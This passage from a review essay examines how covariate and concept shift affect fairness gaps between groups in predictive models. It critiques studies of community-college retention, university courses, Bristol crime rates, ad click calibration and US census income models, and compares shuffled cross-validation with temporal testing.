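When one group underwent covariate shift alone, the AUC gap stayed flat however far back the training window went. This result depends heavily on the design, which tests every model in the series on the same people, those of the last period. The flat line therefore means that older records did not spoil the fitted coefficients, but the gap could still differ between the people of period 1 and those of period 50. In the earlier example with strong and weak applications, a change in the applicants alone moved the equal opportunity gap by 33 points.

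The model also had the same form as the process that generated the outcomes, since both were logistic. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved that when the true relation has the form the model assumes, no method does better under covariate shift than maximum likelihood on the old data, up to a constant factor. Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a logistic regression. The remaining error shrinks as the data grow, and 5,000 records per period is plenty for 19 inputs. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) also simulated logistic outcomes with a logistic model and found that shifting the inputs had only a minor effect on test error.

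Ge and colleagues' guarantee fails when the model has the wrong form. In a hypothetical example, students who do 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 hours of paid work a week have a 50%, 60%, 70%, 60% or 50% chance of passing, respectively, and this never changes. In past intakes nobody worked more than 10 hours, so a logistic regression with hours as its only input predicts that the chance of passing keeps rising with hours. If group B's next intake works 10 to 20 hours, the model ranks those students in reverse order, and their AUC falls below 0.5. Group A's AUC is unchanged if its members still work 10 hours or less. Covariate shift alone has then produced a large AUC gap between the groups. Real student data are probably closer to this example than to the simulation, because nobody knows the true form of the relation.

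### Drift along two attributes

Yao and colleagues also simulated two binary attributes at once, which divide people into four intersectional groups, as sex and minority status do. One group on each attribute underwent concept shift. For people in both drifting groups, the disparity could shrink when the two drifts went in the same direction and grow, giving a larger AUC gap, when they went in opposite directions. The combined effect on these people was not the sum of the two separate effects.

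This is plausible because the groups share coefficients. If the relation changes in the same way for several groups, a model trained on old records makes similar errors for all of them, and much of the loss cancels out when the gap between groups is calculated. If it changes in opposite ways, coefficients that fit one group better will fit another worse. The size of the effect should depend on the sizes of the groups and on how the drifts combine where they overlap, so the simulation is better evidence that direction matters than of how much it matters.

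Checking each attribute separately can miss such gaps. Suppose the true positive rate is 60% for minority women, 80% for other women, 80% for minority men and 60% for other men, with equally many positives in each group. The rate is then 70% for women, men, minority students and non-minority students, so comparing by gender alone or minority status alone shows no gap. In *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023) found such hidden disparities in models that predict dropout at four US universities.

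They also proposed the measure that Yao and colleagues use to summarize differences among several groups, which is the largest difference between any two groups' AUCs. Like other absolute differences, it can stay the same size from one test to the next even when the pair of groups that produces it changes.

### Records from 23 colleges

The field test uses 1,307,789 first-year students who entered 23 community colleges in one southern US state between autumn 2010 and autumn 2021. The outcome is retention, meaning the student enrols at the same college again the following autumn. Yao and colleagues tested models on the 2021 entrants at each college. They trained first on the 2020 entrants, then on the 2019 and 2020 entrants, and so on back to 2010.

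More history did not always help. As the window grew, the AUC hardly changed at some colleges, improved slowly at others, and rose and then fell at a third group. The rise and fall would be expected if extra records help at first and outdated ones later do harm.

The evidence that concept shift caused the declines is mixed. Across all colleges and windows, neither kind of shift had a statistically significant main effect on AUC. Yao and colleagues then divided the training sets into thirds by size. In the largest third, more concept shift was associated with a lower AUC (coefficient −0.5412, p = .003). They suggest that noise in the smaller training sets hides the effect. This is reasonable, but a finding from a split made after a null result is weaker evidence than one from a split planned in advance.

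They seem to misread another coefficient, the interaction between covariate and concept shift. It became more positive with larger training sets, which they take to mean that the two shifts compound each other's damage. But the outcome in their equation is AUC, where higher is better, so a positive interaction means that concept shift lowers AUC less when covariate shift is larger. That would fit the simulation, in which both shifts together did less harm than concept shift alone.

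### Estimating concept shift from similar students

Yao and colleagues knew the true coefficients in the simulation, so they could calculate each test record's chance of a yes under both the training and test coefficients, then average the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two. The divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. If a student's chance of passing goes from 50% to 70%, the divergence is about 0.02 in natural logarithms, where the maximum is 0.69.

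The colleges' true coefficients are unknown, so there they estimated each student's chance of returning from similar students:

1. They put all inputs on the same scale and compressed them with principal component analysis, which replaces many inputs with a few combinations that keep most of the variation.
2. For each student, they found the *k* nearest neighbours in this smaller space and took the share of them who returned. If 12 of a student's 20 nearest neighbours returned, the estimated chance is 60%.
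3. They did this in the training years and in the test year, and calculated the divergence between the two sets of estimates.

The method assumes no particular formula, but it can mistake changes in the inputs for concept shift. Suppose a student's chance of returning is always 50% with an entrance mark of 50, 60% with a mark of 60 and 70% with a mark of 70. Marks centre on 50 in the old intakes and on 70 in the new one. A student with a mark of 60 will then have mostly lower-scoring neighbours in the old intakes and mostly higher-scoring neighbours in the new one. The method might estimate the student's chance of returning as 57% from the old intakes and 63% from the new one, although the true chance was 60% both times.

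Yao and colleagues tried to remove this problem. They used a random forest to predict the concept-shift score from a covariate-shift score, which averages the changes in all the inputs, and kept only the part the forest could not predict. This correction can remove too much. At the colleges, both scores tended to rise as the window reached further back, so the forest may have attributed some real concept shift to changes in the inputs, and the correction would then have discarded it. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to the scaling of the inputs, to their number and to regions with few students. This sensitivity matters most for small groups. In these data, the average college has about 4,700 students per entry year, about 600 of them men from underrepresented minorities, and a small college has far fewer.

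Chen and Xia show that when the old and new data do not overlap at all, the usual measure of concept shift can take any value, because the old data do not determine what would have happened to people like those in the new data. They instead pair each old record with nearby new ones and compare the outcomes within pairs. But when outcomes are noisy, this estimate is too high. Two students who each have a 60% chance of returning will differ in outcome 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the estimate would be 0.48 even if nothing had changed. Chen and Xia expect this bias to be small when the inputs predict the outcome well, but inputs often do not predict student retention well.

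*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) treats its measures of shift as exploratory, because estimates from a finite sample cannot show that a particular kind of shift caused a change in performance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests directly whether a shift in inputs or outcomes has caused a large loss of performance in any subgroup, rather than relating one summary score to another. It then tests which variables explain the loss.

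### Concept shift and the AUC gap at the colleges

For the fairness analysis, Yao and colleagues divided students into four groups by sex and underrepresented-minority status. No group consistently had the most shift or the lowest AUC across the colleges. For each training window, they calculated the difference between the groups with the most and least concept shift, did the same for covariate shift, and used both differences in a regression to predict the AUC gap. The regression gave each college its own baseline, so it compared training windows within a college.

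| Difference between groups in | Coefficient | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept shift | 0.5558 | .002 | 0.20 to 0.91 |
| Covariate shift | 0.0055 | .916 | −0.10 to 0.11 |

The intervals follow from the coefficients and p-values under a normal approximation. When the difference in concept shift was 0.1 larger, the AUC gap was about 0.056 larger on average. The coefficient in the simulation was also positive (2.5089), but the two sizes can't be compared because the two parts measured concept shift differently. The null result for covariate shift is consistent with Deho and colleagues, who found no correlation between drift in the data and the resulting unfairness.

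These intervals are probably too narrow. Each college has only 11 possible windows, for a total of 253, and each college's windows are nested because they all end with the students who entered in 2020, during the pandemic. All the windows are also tested on the same year, 2021, so they provide much less information than 253 independent tests would and can't show whether that year was typical. Still, the agreement with the simulation makes it more credible that the gap depends on how differently the groups have changed. A college that wants to predict whether its gap will grow would have to estimate that difference before the new outcomes arrive, but Yao and colleagues needed the 2021 outcomes to calculate it.

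The AUC gap also leaves out much of what matters once a college acts on the scores. Yao and colleagues chose AUC because a fixed threshold may not keep its meaning as the data change, and Gardner and colleagues chose it because neither prediction is inherently the favourable one when the aim is to help students. But a college has to choose a threshold to decide which students to offer tutoring. Suppose two group A students who returned have scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and two who left have 0.6 and 0.2. In group B, the scores are 0.9 and 0.3 for those who returned and 0.4 and 0.2 for those who left. The AUC is 0.75 in both groups. If the college predicts a return for scores of 0.5 or more, its true positive rate is 100% in A and 50% in B. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) notes that equal AUCs guarantee only that the groups' curves of true against false positive rates cross somewhere, which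 may be far from the threshold in use.

AUC is similarly unaffected by label shift, a change in base rates alone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that, at a given threshold and AUC, precision and the false positive rate both rise with a group's base rate. So where the AUC gap held steady at these colleges, the gaps in precision and error rates may still have changed.

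## The same data tested both ways

Unlike Yao and colleagues, Deho and colleagues ran shuffled cross-validation as well as temporal holdout on the same data, in a study published in *Machine Learning* in January 2025. Two studies from 2026 make similar comparisons, one with crime rates in Bristol and one with online advertising.

Deho and colleagues shuffled only the earliest period of each data set, so none of their models trained on later records. A difference between their two results therefore comes mostly from who is in the test set. The Bristol and advertising studies shuffled the whole table, as a developer usually would, so the training data can also contribute to the difference.

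### Five data sets in three periods

Deho and colleagues trained on the earliest period and tested on two later ones.

| Data set | Records | Outcome | Groups by | Earliest period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NWF, a university course | 1,427 | pass or fail | citizenship | 2015–16 | 2017–19 | 2020 |
| ITF, a university course | 1,246 | pass or fail | citizenship | 2015–16 | 2017–19 | 2020 |
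| Bank Account Fraud | 319,672 | fraud or none | age | months 0–2 | month 6 | month 7 |
| Adult, from a US census | 45,063 | income above $50,000 | gender | original data | altered copy | second altered copy |
| COMPAS, Florida defendants | 6,172 | reoffending within two years | race | original data | altered copy | second altered copy |

NWF and ITF are code names for two compulsory science and technology courses at an Australian university. Their records describe how students used Moodle, an online learning platform, in their first semester. (For NWF, the paper's text puts the boundary a year later, with 2015–2017 as the earliest period and 2018–2019 as the second.)

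For the shuffled test, the researchers ran 5-fold cross-validation on the earliest period 40 times, with a new shuffle each time, which gave 200 rounds. For the later tests, they drew 200 bootstrap samples from the earliest period, trained a model on each and tested it on both later periods. A bootstrap sample has as many records as the original data, drawn at random with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all.

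Four of the algorithms are ordinary, such as logistic regression and random forests. The other seven are designed to make a model fairer. Three alter the data before training, two build fairness into the training, and two alter the predictions afterwards. Each of the five that work before or after training can be combined with any of the four ordinary algorithms, so with the two that work during training there are 22 fairness models. Seven of the 10 metrics compare groups, among them demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and three measure fairness between individuals.

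Deho and colleagues define each gap as the unprivileged group's value minus the privileged group's, where "unprivileged" means historically disadvantaged. They read any negative gap as unfairness against the unprivileged group and any positive gap as unfairness in its favour. For error rates, this reading conflicts with their formula, under which a gap of +0.07 means the unprivileged group has the higher error rate. Either the formula or the reading has its sign reversed, so it is unclear which group their error-rate results put at a disadvantage, though a change of sign still shows when the disadvantage shifts from one group to the other.

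### From least fair to fairest

None of the 22 fairness models consistently kept both its fairness and its accuracy across metrics and data sets. The most striking case, from the ITF course, was a set of gradient-boosted trees trained on inputs that a procedure called the disparate impact remover had adjusted to look more alike in the two groups. By demographic parity, it was the least fair model both in shuffled cross-validation on the 2015–16 students and when tested on the 2017–19 students, but the fairest on the 2020 students.

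So shuffling correctly identified the worst model for the relatively ordinary second period but got it exactly wrong for the third. A temporal holdout that ended in 2019 would have made the same mistake. The third period was the first year of the pandemic, when students who had studied in lecture halls came to depend on online platforms, so it is a good test of how a shock can affect a fairness ranking but a poor guide to an ordinary year.

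In the NWF course, the same combination of algorithms had an error-rate gap of −0.06 in the second period and +0.07 in 2020. Both figures come from models trained on the earliest period, so the difference is due to the students tested. A developer who tested only on the second period would have expected the wrong group to be at a disadvantage in 2020, which shows the risk of relying on one later period. The reversal is not evidence against shuffled cross-validation, because neither figure was produced that way.

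The reversal may also depend on very few students. NWF has about 240 students a year if its intakes were of similar size. If a quarter of the 2020 students were in the smaller group, 7 percentage points of that group's error rate would be about four people. Fairness results for small groups can change even when the data are split at random instead of by date. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) drew 20 random splits of the Adult and COMPAS data, and for one small group, a test with a fixed limit on the demographic parity gap found a violation in about half of them.

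On the bank fraud data, a synthetic set generated from real bank records, the choice of algorithm mattered more than the period. In all three periods, the disparate impact remover appeared fairest by equalized odds with gradient-boosted trees and least fair with a random forest. The random forest model disadvantaged the unprivileged group, while the support vector machine model seemed to favour that group. The most important inputs hardly drifted in these data, so a shuffled result should carry over to later data. The prejudice remover, which penalizes a model during training if its predictions depend on the group, did best overall. On the bank data it came close to perfect equalized odds in every period, with little loss of accuracy, but the age groups in those data have equal base rates, which makes the task easier.

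### Drift and the size of the gap

Deho and colleagues also asked whether drift in the inputs predicts the gap. For each group, they measured how far the six most important inputs had drifted since the earliest period, then took the difference between the groups. They measured drift with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence that Yao and colleagues used, scaled to have a maximum of 1.

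In the NWF course, the unprivileged group's inputs drifted more than the other group's in both later periods, by 0.15 in the second and 0.20 in the third. But the equalized odds gap fell from 0.07 to 0.05, and the error-rate gap changed sign. Deho and colleagues found similar mismatches with other models and data sets, and they concluded from these results that drift and unfairness do not correlate.

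One reason may be that a distance does not show which way the inputs moved. Suppose half of the students in each group log in often, and the model predicts a pass for those who do. If group A stays the same and the share in group B rises to 80%, the demographic parity gap, B minus A, goes from zero to +30 points. If the share in group B instead falls to 20%, the gap goes to −30. The drift in group B, measured by Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.27 in both cases.

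Small groups also appear to drift more than large ones because of sampling noise. If an input has ten equally common values and there are 50 students in each of two periods, the distance between the periods will typically be about 0.25 even if nothing has changed. With 500 students in each period, it will be about 0.08. Deho and colleagues treat distances of 0.1 or more as significant. If the unprivileged group is the smaller one in the course data, some of its extra drift could be noise.

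Their conclusion that there is no correlation is also stronger than their evidence. Each data set has only two later periods, so there are few independent points, no matter how many models and metrics they add. Their results also give some sign that large and unequal drift does go with larger gaps. One gap reached 0.28 in NWF, where important inputs such as the time of the last login drifted significantly, while the gaps were small in the bank data, where the drift in the two groups differed by at most 0.03. However, the two data sets also differ in many other ways, including their size.

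That would be closer to what members of the same team had found before. In *When the Past != The Future*, Deho, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured drift in the inputs and outcomes of a student data set. They found that unfairness was directly proportional to drift, and that drift in the inputs mattered more than drift in the outcomes. The two findings can be reconciled if drift makes a larger gap more likely but does not determine its size or sign in a given year. A college could then treat drift as a reason to measure the gap again, but could not calculate the new gap from the drift.

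### Other differences between the two tests

The shuffled and later tests of Deho and colleagues differ in their training data as well as in time. In 5-fold cross-validation, each model trains on 80% of the records. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct records, because some are drawn more than once. If the earliest period had 500 students, with 50 in the smaller group, cross-validation would train on about 40 different students from that group and the bootstrap on about 32. Some of the difference between the test results could therefore come from training on fewer distinct students, especially in the two courses. A fairer comparison would test each bootstrap model on both the students its sample left out and the later students.

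The error bars show how much the average gap varies over the 200 models. They do not include the sampling error from having only one set of students in each later period. Training more models would shrink the bars but would not reduce that sampling error, because the number of students from 2020 would stay the same.

Adult and COMPAS have no dates, so Deho and colleagues created artificial later periods for them. They added an amount based on each input's average to the most important inputs, and spread the changes at random across groups. This tests how a model responds to altered inputs, but it can't show how much real populations change. It probably doesn't produce pure covariate shift either. For example, the alteration might raise a defendant's earlier convictions from two to five but still record that he did not reoffend. When this happens to many records, the relation between convictions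 and reoffending changes, which is concept shift.

Deho and colleagues assume that this relation stays the same in all five data sets because they have too little data to check it. The assumption is least convincing for the 2020 courses. A student who rarely logged in to Moodle in 2016 might still have attended every lecture, whereas a student who rarely logged in during the pandemic may have stopped studying. If the meaning of a login changed more for one group than for the other, the gap could shift a lot without any matching drift in the inputs.

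That leaves the two courses and the bank data as evidence about change over time. They show that a fairness ranking from shuffled data can fail completely, but there are too few datasets, and the courses are too small, to show how often this happens.

### Crime rates in Bristol's wards

*Failing on Bias Mitigation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of test on public data about Bristol's 34 wards, its local electoral districts. The models predict the number of crimes of a given type per 1,000 residents in each ward and year. The inputs include census figures on ethnicity and religion, jobs, school absence and free school meals. The study did not test a system in use.

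For the temporal test, they trained on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested on 2022. For the random test, they mixed all the years and held out 20% of the rows. The outcome is numeric, so they measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and actual rates. They grouped the wards by a feature such as the share of Chinese residents, splitting them at the midpoint between the lowest and highest shares. The gap is the absolute difference in mean error between the high and low wards, so it doesn't show which group had the larger error. Each cell below lists the temporal result first and the random result second.

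| Temporal / random | Neural network | Decision tree | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 5.07 / 5.09 | 4.45 / 4.81 | 3.49 / 3.10 | 5.33 / 5.22 |
| Gap, Middle East | 8.95 / 5.01 | 6.45 / 5.08 | 7.47 / 4.57 | 11.53 / 8.14 |
| Gap, Chinese | 13.23 / 13.50 | 11.51 / 13.28 | 14.48 / 10.70 | 20.20 / 19.04 |
| Gap, Christian | 2.13 / 2.25 | 1.93 / 2.66 | 1.86 / 1.87 | 3.44 / 2.74 |
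| Gap, Buddhist | 3.59 / 4.75 | 3.65 / 4.76 | 4.25 / 3.52 | 6.68 / 5.24 |

Overall error is similar on both tests, and two of the four models do slightly better on the 2022 data than on the random rows. But the gap between wards with high and low shares of Middle Eastern residents is larger on the 2022 data in all four models. For the neural network, the gap is 8.95 on the 2022 data and 5.01 on the random rows, although its overall error is almost the same on both. In the other 12 comparisons, the gap is larger on the 2022 data five times and smaller seven times, so neither test consistently gives the larger gap.

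When one group is small, a gap can grow this much without visibly changing the overall error. If three of the 34 wards were in the high group and the error there rose by 4, the overall error would rise by only 4 × 3/34, or about 0.35. A small improvement in the other 31 wards could cancel that.

Linear regression's results differed most between the two tests. It explained about two thirds of the variation in the random test (*R*² = 0.66), but on the 2022 data its average error was above 100 and its *R*² was below zero. Bo and colleagues left it out of the fairness analysis because it performed so badly, but a developer who had run only the random test might have kept it.

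The other models' similar overall errors are not very surprising, because the same wards appear in both the training and test data however the rows are divided. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* shows, with other data, that a split by date does not hold out repeated units. Each ward's 2021 census figures are the same in every year's rows, so together they identify the ward. A flexible model can learn the usual rate of each type of crime in each ward and repeat it. Removing race and religion from the inputs barely changed the neural network's gap for Chinese residents (13.43 before and 13.50 after, in the random test), probably because the other inputs identify the wards nearly as well. Repeated wards are fine if a council wants predictions for the same wards next year, but the results give little evidence of how the models would do in a new area.

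The test year may also have been easy to predict. Crime in Bristol fell sharply during the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021, and Bo and colleagues note that crime generally returns to normal levels after such disruptions. The Bristol training data also included the pandemic, whereas the models for the Australian courses were tested on the pandemic year.

With only 34 wards, the groups can be tiny. Chinese residents make up less than 1% of the population in most wards but 7.6% in Central ward, so the midpoint is close to 4% and Central may be the only ward above it. There are about ten rows per ward and year, so the temporal gap for this feature could be based on about ten predictions for one ward. Central is also a city centre, where many victims and offenders live elsewhere, so its crime rates per resident are probably high. The same percentage error is larger in absolute terms where rates are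 high, so the gap may have more to do with Central being a city centre than with its share of Chinese residents.

### Bias mitigation in the two tests

Bo and colleagues then tried four ways of narrowing the gaps: duplicating rows from the smaller group, creating artificial rows by averaging real ones, adding random noise to duplicated rows, and giving rows from the smaller group more weight. They counted a method as effective if it reduced the gap by more than 25%. With four methods, four models and four features, each test had 64 attempts. Three were effective in the temporal test and six in the random one.

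Some attempts to reduce the gaps made them much larger. In the temporal test, adding noise raised the neural network's gap for Chinese residents from 13.23 to 24.39, and its gap for Buddhist residents from 3.59 to 10.45. Bo and colleagues conclude that mitigation is easier on randomly split data, because these methods assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution. They found that about 58% of the features had shifted significantly between 2016 and 2022. One was free school meals, whose eligibility rules the government changed in 2018.

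Their explanation is plausible, but three successes against six is weak support for it. If mitigation were equally likely to work in either test, nine successes would split at least this unevenly about half the time. The attempts also share wards and models, so they provide less evidence than 128 independent attempts would.

The reported standard deviations suggest another problem. For gradient boosting and the Chinese feature in the random test, the standard deviation of the gap over ten runs was 0.27 without mitigation and 3.66 with reweighting. Reweighting involves no random draws, and in the temporal test it barely changed the standard deviation (0.16 without it and 0.25 with it). Most likely, the runs without mitigation all used one random split, while the runs with mitigation used a new split each time. If so, the drop in the gap from 19.04 to 14.20, which counts as a success for reweighting,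 might reflect only the change of splits.

Four of the six successes in the random test concern this feature. For the Christian and Buddhist features, where the spreads with and without mitigation are similar, reweighting barely changed the gradient boosting gap (from 2.74 to 2.73 and from 5.24 to 5.08). So the random test's advantage in mitigation may not be real.

The same doubt affects the result for Middle Eastern residents. Three of the four random gaps without mitigation barely varied between runs, while the random gaps with mitigation had standard deviations of 1.3 to 3.1. The temporal gaps exceed the random ones by 1.4 to 3.9, so a different random split could have changed the comparison considerably. The agreement of all four models adds little evidence if they were all tested on the same split. Elsewhere in the paper, Bo and colleagues give the neural network's random gap for this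 feature as 2.72 instead of 5.01. The lower figure would make the contrast with 2022 greater, but the discrepancy also shows how uncertain the random gap is.

The Bristol data are best read as an example of a stable overall error with an unstable gap. They do not establish that random splits understate gaps, even for the one feature where all four models agree.

### Calibration in online advertising

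Sample size is not a problem in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026), which uses 40 million records of online advertisements shown over ten days in October 2014. The models predict the chance that a person will click. Liu compared a random split of all ten days with two temporal tests. Each temporal test trained on five days and tested on the next four, and the second started a day later than the first.

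The main metric was expected calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual click rates. The predictions are sorted into 15 bins by predicted probability, and the error is the average absolute difference between the mean prediction and the actual click rate in each bin, with more weight given to bins with more records. The table shows the error in the random test as a percentage of the error on the first day after training. A figure below 100% means the random split made the model look better calibrated.

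| Training days | Test day | Logistic regression | DeepFM | DCN-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–25 October | 26 October | 55% | 55% | 74% |
| 22–26 October | 27 October | 52% | 96% | 117% |

For logistic regression, the random split hid almost half of the calibration error on both days. For DeepFM and DCN-v2, which are neural networks designed for this kind of data, the result depended on the day and on the random numbers that started the training. With three starting points, the figure for DCN-v2 on 26 October was 74%, 104% and 58%. Over all the models and test days, the random split gave the lower error in 20 to 23 of 24 comparisons, depending on the starting point, but the size of the difference varied.

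The results for ranking were different. On 26 October, the random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than the temporal test for all three models. On 27 October, the difference was at most 0.001. Liu points out that the random split had 20% more training records than the first temporal test but only 1% more than the second, so training size may explain part of the first difference. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) removes this complication by giving both tests the same amount of training data. Across 14 data sets with real timestamps, the random test's AUC was 0.023 higher on average, but it was higher in only 57% of the data sets.

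Calibration also did not steadily worsen as the test day moved further from training. In the first temporal test, logistic regression's error rose from 0.0091 on the first day to 0.0116 on the second, then fell to 0.0057 by the fourth. All three models predicted too few clicks on the first two days and too many on the last. Shifting the training window by one day also changed the error on the same test day, by about 20% for 28 October.

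Recent data did not reliably fix the problem. Liu adjusted the predictions using the six hours of records before each test period, and this increased the calibration error in about a third of cases. In the worst case, logistic regression had predicted too few clicks on the evening of 28 October, so the adjustment raised its predictions for the 29th, when they were already too high, and doubled the error. Using the previous 12 hours instead reduced harmful adjustments from 13–17 in 36 to 3–5. Most of this improvement remained when Liu used only 5% of the records, spread over the same 12 hours, so covering more of the day mattered more than having more records.

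Liu did not measure calibration by group, so the study shows that random splits can make calibration look better than it is, but not how they affect a gap between groups. Suppose the calibration error on later data is 0.006 in group A and 0.010 in group B, a gap of −0.004 (A minus B). If a random split halves both errors, the measured gap is −0.002. If it halves only group B's, the measured gap is +0.001, and group A appears to have the worse predictions.

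## Census and bank data tested on later periods

A gap between groups can also stay about the same on later data. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models on US census survey data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on each year's data up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the equal opportunity and demographic parity gaps stayed "essentially constant".

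### Income models from 2014

Much fairness research had relied on the Adult data set, which comes from a single survey in 1994 and so has no later years to test on. Ding and colleagues built a replacement from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. The law requires households to respond, so few people are missing from the data.

They set aside a random fifth of each year's records for testing. Testing the 2014 model on the 2014 records is therefore an ordinary random holdout, and testing it on records from the next four years is a temporal holdout. The gaps were about the same in all five years, so a developer who had tested only on random 2014 records would have predicted the 2018 gaps well. Ding and colleagues recommend *k*-fold cross-validation for all their data sets, and using it to estimate these gaps would probably have done little harm.

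They repeated the test with three fairness interventions. One, called LFR, transforms the inputs so that they reveal less about a person's group, another adds a fairness constraint during training, and the third sets a separate threshold for each group after training. Accuracy declined about as much with each intervention as without one, and the gaps between groups stayed just as steady. A model that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018.

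Steady gaps can be large, as models trained and tested on 2018 data show:

| Income model, 2018 | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap, White minus Black |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7% | +17.7 points |
| LFR | 78.7% | +16.6 points |
| Separate thresholds | 79.2% | +0.3 points |

LFR lowered accuracy by 3 points and barely narrowed the gap, so its stability over time is a weak reason to use it. With samples of this size, the 95% intervals around these gaps are only 0.2 to 0.3 points either way, so even a one-point change between years would probably have been visible.

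Part of the stability of demographic parity follows from its definition, because concept shift alone cannot change a fixed model's selection rates. If wages rise, so that more people with the same schooling and working hours earn over $50,000, the model misses more of the people above the threshold but selects the same people as before. One would therefore expect accuracy to fall while the gap stays constant. The equal opportunity result is better evidence of stability, because the true positive rate depends on what people actually earned. However, if that rate falls by the same amount in both groups, the gap does not change.

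Ding and colleagues also tested models that predict public health insurance, employment, moving house and long commutes. The gaps between groups were steady too, but they were measured by demographic parity, which compares only the models' predictions. If a state had widened eligibility for public insurance, for example, neither the insurance model's predictions nor its gap would have reflected the change.

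Four years is also a short time, but Ding and colleagues compare surveys 24 years apart. A model trained on the 1994 survey had an equal opportunity gap (White minus Black) of 11.5 points, and one trained on the 2018 survey had a gap of 14.8. They use this comparison to show that larger data sets and social progress do not automatically close gaps. It is weak evidence about drift, because the two surveys differ and $50,000 was a much higher income in 1994, when only about a quarter of people earned more.

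### Four years later or another state

Moving a model to another state changed its fairness gaps far more than moving it forward four years. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in the other 49, accuracy and the demographic parity gap varied substantially, and either could improve or worsen. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in the state where it was trained could violate it elsewhere. Using separate thresholds for each group lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in some states and by almost 5 in others.

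They ask why gaps are steadier over time than across states but do not answer the question. One likely reason is that most people who worked in 2018 were already working in 2014, often in the same occupation and place. Another state can have different industries, wages and racial composition.

The comparison is also uneven because the models tested over time used data from the whole country, where regional changes can offset each other. If the equal opportunity gap grew by 4 points in half of the country and shrank by 4 points in the other half, the national gap would hardly change. A public agency that works in one state therefore can't assume that its own gap would have been as steady as the national one.

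### A 2013 model, kept or updated

Ceross and Zhu (2026) cover a longer period in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. They trained models on the 2013 survey and tested them on ten later waves, from 2014 to 2024. The models predict whether a person is a civilian at work. Everyone else counts as a negative, including retired people and employed people who were absent from work. Ceross and Zhu fitted a separate model for each state and did not use sex or race as inputs.

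The study excludes 2020 because the Census Bureau did not release its standard one-year estimates for that year, and the public records carried experimental survey weights (the number of people each record represents). The omission is understandable, but it removes the first year of the pandemic, which would have been a hard test for a model of employment.

Their question is whether an audit can reliably tell if updating a model has narrowed the gap, compared with leaving the model alone. In each wave, the old and updated models make predictions for the same people. Ceross and Zhu subtract the old model's absolute gap from the updated model's and average the differences over the waves. With three invented waves, the calculation looks like this:

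| Wave | Old model's gap | Updated model's gap | Difference in absolute gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| 2 | +9 | +7 | −2 |
| 3 | +10 | +9 | −1 |
| Average | | | −1 |

Updating narrowed the gap by 1 point on average, although the updated model's gap was larger in wave 3 than in wave 1. Comparing the two models cancels out changes that affect both equally. If both gaps had grown together from 8 to 20 points, the difference between them would have been zero throughout. So the method measures how much the choice of model affects the gap, but not whether the gap is stable.

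In the census data, updating on a fixed schedule made little difference on average:

| Groups and metric | Average change in the absolute gap from updating | States where updating widened the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, true positive rate | +0.09 points | 23 of 35 |
| Sex, false positive rate | −0.52 points | 1 of 35 |
| Race, true positive rate | −0.72 points | 3 of 29 |
| Race, false positive rate | −0.56 points | 9 of 29 |

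All four averages are below 1 point, even though the old models relied on eleven-year-old data by 2024. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that a census model's gap need not grow as the model ages. But these are averages over waves and states, so a large increase in the gap in one wave could cancel a large decrease in another. The averages also include only states with enough records from each group in every wave, which excludes the places where small groups would make the gap hardest to measure.

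The race result for false positives is particularly fragile. When Ceross and Zhu weighted each record by the number of people it represented, the average changed sign and the weighted interval included zero, although every prediction stayed the same. Counting survey records and counting the people they represent can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether updating helped.

They also tried updating a model only when an alarm went off. For the comparison by race, an alarm based on the model's overall loss led to an update in about a fifth of the states, while one based on the gaps led to an update in 93%. These counts don't show whether the loss or the gaps changed more, because each alarm had its own threshold. Gaps are also noisier than an overall average because they are based on fewer people. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Ding and colleagues, who found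 gaps steadier than accuracy.

### Whether an early comparison lasts

Ceross and Zhu's simulations suggest that a few periods can be too few to judge whether updating has been worthwhile. They ran 400 simulations for each of two kinds of drift, which increased gradually over ten periods. In one, the relation between inputs and outcome changed only in the smaller group. In the other, the inputs and that relation changed in both groups, but differently in each. The table shows how much scheduled updating changed the gap on average, in percentage points, over the first five, the first eight and all ten periods.

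| Drift and metric | First 5 periods | First 8 periods | All 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, true positive rate | −0.001 | −0.035 | −0.055 |
| One group, false positive rate | +0.087 | +0.018 | −0.105 |
| Combined, true positive rate | +0.040 | −0.128 | −0.424 |
| Combined, false positive rate | +0.081 | −0.283 | −0.696 |

Including the two kinds of alarm, there were 12 such comparisons. After five periods, updating appeared to have widened the gap in nine of them. After ten periods, it had narrowed the gap in all 12, so the direction of the early result held in only three. However, the early differences were all below 0.1 points, and scheduled updating only began in the fourth period, so the models had had little time to diverge. The simulated drift also kept growing in one direction, which made updating more valuable over time. In matching simulations without drift, scheduled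 updating widened the false positive rate gap by about 0.3 points.

When only one group drifted, scheduled updating slightly narrowed the gap in true positive rates, but it also lowered the rate by about 1.2 points in both groups.

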